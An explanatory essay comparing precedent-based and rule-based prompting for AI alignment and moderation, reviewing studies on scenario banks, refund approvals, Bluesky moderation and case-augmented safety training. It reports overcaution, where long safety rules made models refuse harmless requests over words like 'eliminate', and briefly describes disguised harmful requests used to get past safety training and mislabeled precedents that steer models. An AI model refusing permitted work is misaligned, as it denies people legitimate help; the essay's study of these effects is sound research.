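In law, a judge must follow a binding precedent even when the judge would have decided differently. Chen and Zhang's procedure enforces this automatically, since the vote settles the outcome whatever the participant thinks of the new case. To find out whether that matters, Chen and Zhang also asked participants for their own decision after they had reviewed the 15 cases and marked the precedents, and left them free to depart from the precedents they had just chosen.

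In the four groups where binding precedents helped, these free decisions were not significantly more accurate than decisions based on rules (p-values from 0.266 to 0.635). Seeing the right cases and identifying which ones applied was apparently not enough to improve accuracy significantly. The result was reversed in r/AmItheAsshole, where free decisions were 20.0 points more accurate than rule-based ones (p = 0.020) and binding precedents brought no significant gain. The moderators' leniency doesn't obviously explain why participants there did better when they could overrule their precedents.

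The study had so few participants that it could have missed a moderate benefit from non-binding cases. Chen and Zhang compared each method with rules but did not report a direct test of binding against non-binding precedents. Still, the finding is a warning for in-context alignment, because demonstrations in a prompt are also non-binding.

Language models may follow past cases more closely than people do, but Chen and Zhang could not test this. They left out a non-binding version for GPT-4 Turbo because the precedents did not all fit into one prompt. In principle, a binding version could also handle open-ended responses. The retrieved scenarios would vote on a response class, and the model would then be prompted to write a response of that class. With *SPICA*'s five classes, the vote would work as it does for the five toxicity ratings. Voting would also make the model's behavior easier to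 check, because a developer could see which scenarios had determined the class.

### How models use recorded decisions

In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models a prompt containing a written policy, a request for something such as a refund, and three past cases as non-binding precedents. They changed either the facts of the past cases or the decisions recorded with them. The main experiment used 65 close calls, meaning requests that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes approved and sometimes denied when the prompt contained no past cases.

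In one request, a customer wants a refund for a cooperative game because an update removed the cooperative mode. The customer bought the game nine days earlier and has played it for three hours. The policy guarantees refunds only for less than two hours of play and leaves other requests to the company's discretion. When three near-copies of the request had "deny" as their recorded decision, DeepSeek approved the request in none of six attempts. When Yao and colleagues changed only those decisions to "approve", DeepSeek approved it in all six.

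Over the 65 requests, changing the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised the approval rate by 41.7 percentage points. Past decisions therefore strongly influence models, even when the models are given the rules and told to apply them. But the models followed wrong decisions as well as right ones. This is a serious risk for a bank like *SPICA*'s, where the preferred response may come from only two raters who happened to agree.

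The effect depended heavily on similarity. Changing the decisions on near-copies of the request itself moved approval by 43 points. In another run, the near-copies came from a different request under the same policy, and changing their decisions moved approval by only 9 points. So a mislabeled scenario probably does the most damage when it is very close to the query, which is also when similarity-only selection ranks it first. A bank full of near-copies, such as the legal-advice team's method would produce, would be the most vulnerable to mislabeled scenarios.

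The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When no decisions were shown, cases whose facts supported approval made DeepSeek approve 26.2 points less often than cases whose facts supported denial. Yao and colleagues suggest that the request looks weaker by comparison, since three hours of play seems long when three past customers each played for less than two. The drop was about the same for requests that human annotators would approve (24.6 points) as for those they would deny (23.3), so the model was not simply correcting its mistakes. A demonstration can thus affect a response through its query as well as its recommended answer.

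### When the written rules are better

Chen and Zhang compared cases with fairly weak rules. Their list of signs of toxicity didn't say how toxic a post had to be for a rating of 3 or 4, and community guidelines are often vague. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) used a benchmark of 4,000 posts to compare examples of past moderation decisions with a policy of about 3,000 words from the social network Bluesky. The policy included detailed instructions on what falls under each label and what is exempt.

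On a random sample of 1,000 posts, Gemini 3.5 had an F1 score of 0.60 with the policy and 0.59 with the best choice of examples. F1 combines the share of violations that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are right, and a perfect score is 1. The two results are practically the same, especially as only 2.7% of the posts were unsafe. But examples made the leading commercial models about three times as slow and expensive, and open models more than six times as slow.

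The two studies probably differ partly because their correct answers came from different sources. Majumdar and colleagues labeled the posts by applying Bluesky's categories, which favors a model that has the policy. Chen and Zhang used moderators' actions and group votes as the correct answers, and this favors a model that has past decisions. A scenario bank is closer to Chen and Zhang's case, because no group has written a policy on how a model should answer questions about religion or friendship.

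Developers can use cases and written rules together. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026), adding retrieved precedents to a complete list of rules raised one model's scores by 5 to 22 points in three evaluations, though another model benefited much less. Cases can also make a policy easier to change. In the system in *Case as Judge* (2026), moderators put a new policy into effect by relabeling stored cases. When a model works from a written policy instead, even a small change in wording can alter its decision on the same content.

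### Short principles with cases for safety

All these tasks end in a choice from a short list, such as keep or remove. In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared rules and cases for full responses to harmful and harmless requests. They started from deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of training models to reason about detailed safety rules before responding. They asked whether weaker open models need so many rules.

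The first experiment changed only the prompt. One version contained long safety rules covering 12 kinds of hazard, from violent crime to election fraud, and told the model to cite the rules that applied. The other contained a few short principles, such as respecting social norms and the law, and cases illustrating them. Both told the model to analyze the request before answering. The table shows how often three models complied with 313 harmful requests.

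| Model | No safety prompt | Long rules | Short principles with cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0.64% | 2.56% | 0.32% |
| Llama-3 70B | 1.28% | 0.64% | 0.00% |
| Deepthought-8B | 6.22% | 1.61% | 0.32% |

The version with cases did best for all three models, but the absolute differences are small. The smaller Llama gave eight harmful answers with long rules, two with no safety prompt and one with cases. Cases also did better than long rules when Jin and colleagues disguised the requests to get past the models' safety training. In those tests, though, both Llama models were mostly safer with no safety prompt, so asking them to reason about safety seems to have given them more chances to find reasons to answer.

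Long rules also made all three models less helpful on 250 harmless requests. Jin and colleagues think the rules made the models look for dangerous words, such as "eliminate" in a question about eliminating jobs at a company. They report an advantage for cases in the prompt on harmful and disguised requests, but don't claim one on harmless requests.

The experiment can't show that the cases made the difference, because the version with cases also had much shorter rules and did not ask for citations. Testing the shorter rules alone would have helped separate these effects. The experiment also didn't test a scenario bank, since the system matched cases to a request by hazard category at most, without searching for similar ones, and the cases carried no ratings from any group of people. Refusal was the right answer to every harmful request, whereas groups disagree about how best to answer contested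 questions.

Jin and colleagues then used the cases for training, in a method they call case-augmented deliberative alignment (CADA). The model reasons about harmful requests with principles and cases in its prompt. It loses a point for complying, gets nothing for a bare refusal and gains a point for a refusal with reasons. Another penalty keeps it close to its original behavior. After training on 500 requests, Deepthought-8B complied with 0.2% of the harmful requests and answered 91.2% of the harmless ones, up from 88.8%. The smaller Llama improved only slightly on both. CADA changes the model's weights, so it is not in-context alignment, but the results suggest that training with cases can teach a model to refuse harmful requests without making it refuse everything.

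### What precedent needs from principles

Jin and colleagues kept a few principles alongside their cases, and legal theory offers reasons to think that cases need principles. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares the alignment of AI models with theories of how judges should decide cases. Caputo wrote most of the essay in 2024 and has since started working with the University of Washington researchers behind the legal-advice cases and case law grounding.

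The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart described rules and examples as the two main ways to tell people in advance how to behave. Both leave some things unclear. A rule against vehicles in a park doesn't settle what counts as a vehicle, though decisions on particular cases help to fill in its meaning. Similarly, when a father takes off his hat on entering a church and tells his son to do the same, the boy still has to work out which features of the act to copy.

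Precedent is especially useful to groups that disagree. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out that people can accept the same outcome in a case without sharing a reason for it, which he calls an incompletely theorized agreement. Ratings in a scenario bank allow this kind of agreement. One member of group A might want a model to decline personal questions because they are private, and another because machines know nothing about friendship. Both would rate declining highly without first having to negotiate a common principle.

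Without recorded reasons, it is hard to tell which precedents apply to a new query. As Sunstein acknowledges, any two cases are alike and different in countless ways, so an analogy requires some view of which similarities matter. The cases alone can't provide that view. The question about lying to a friend is a good precedent for the one about believing in God only if the model's role matters more than the subject. Ranking by agreement and strength of preference can put the friend question first, but it doesn't record why that question should apply.

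Caputo makes a related criticism of the legal-advice cases. Experts chose which facts to vary, so the bank covers only the distinctions they thought of, and a model may not generalize from the intended distinction. If a set of cases differs only in the user's age and people's judgments change at 18, a model may well infer that minors need different treatment. Isolating every relevant fact in this way would take an enormous number of cases.

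As an alternative, Caputo suggests starting from principles that members of the public choose, such as fairness. A language model would write cases that apply each principle in different settings, and people would judge whether each application reflects what they meant and explain why. A case that involves several principles would go to people who had chosen different ones. If they still favored the same outcome, that outcome could serve as a fixed point for later decisions. Where principles conflict, higher-level principles would determine which takes priority, an idea Caputo adapts from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Nobody has tested this proposal, and removing the experts would lose questions that few members of the public would think to ask, such as the immigration status of somebody charged with drunk driving.

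A smaller change would be to store reasons with the cases, as courts do when they publish opinions. *GLARE* (2025), a system for predicting legal judgments, has a model write out why the charge in each past case was correct and similar charges were not, because facts and outcomes alone encourage shallow matching. *CHAIRO* (2026) has a model derive rules from retrieved moderation cases when a new case arrives. For a scenario bank, raters could add a sentence on why they preferred a response. Reasons written by a model would be cheaper, but the model could attribute a principle to a group whose members don't hold it.
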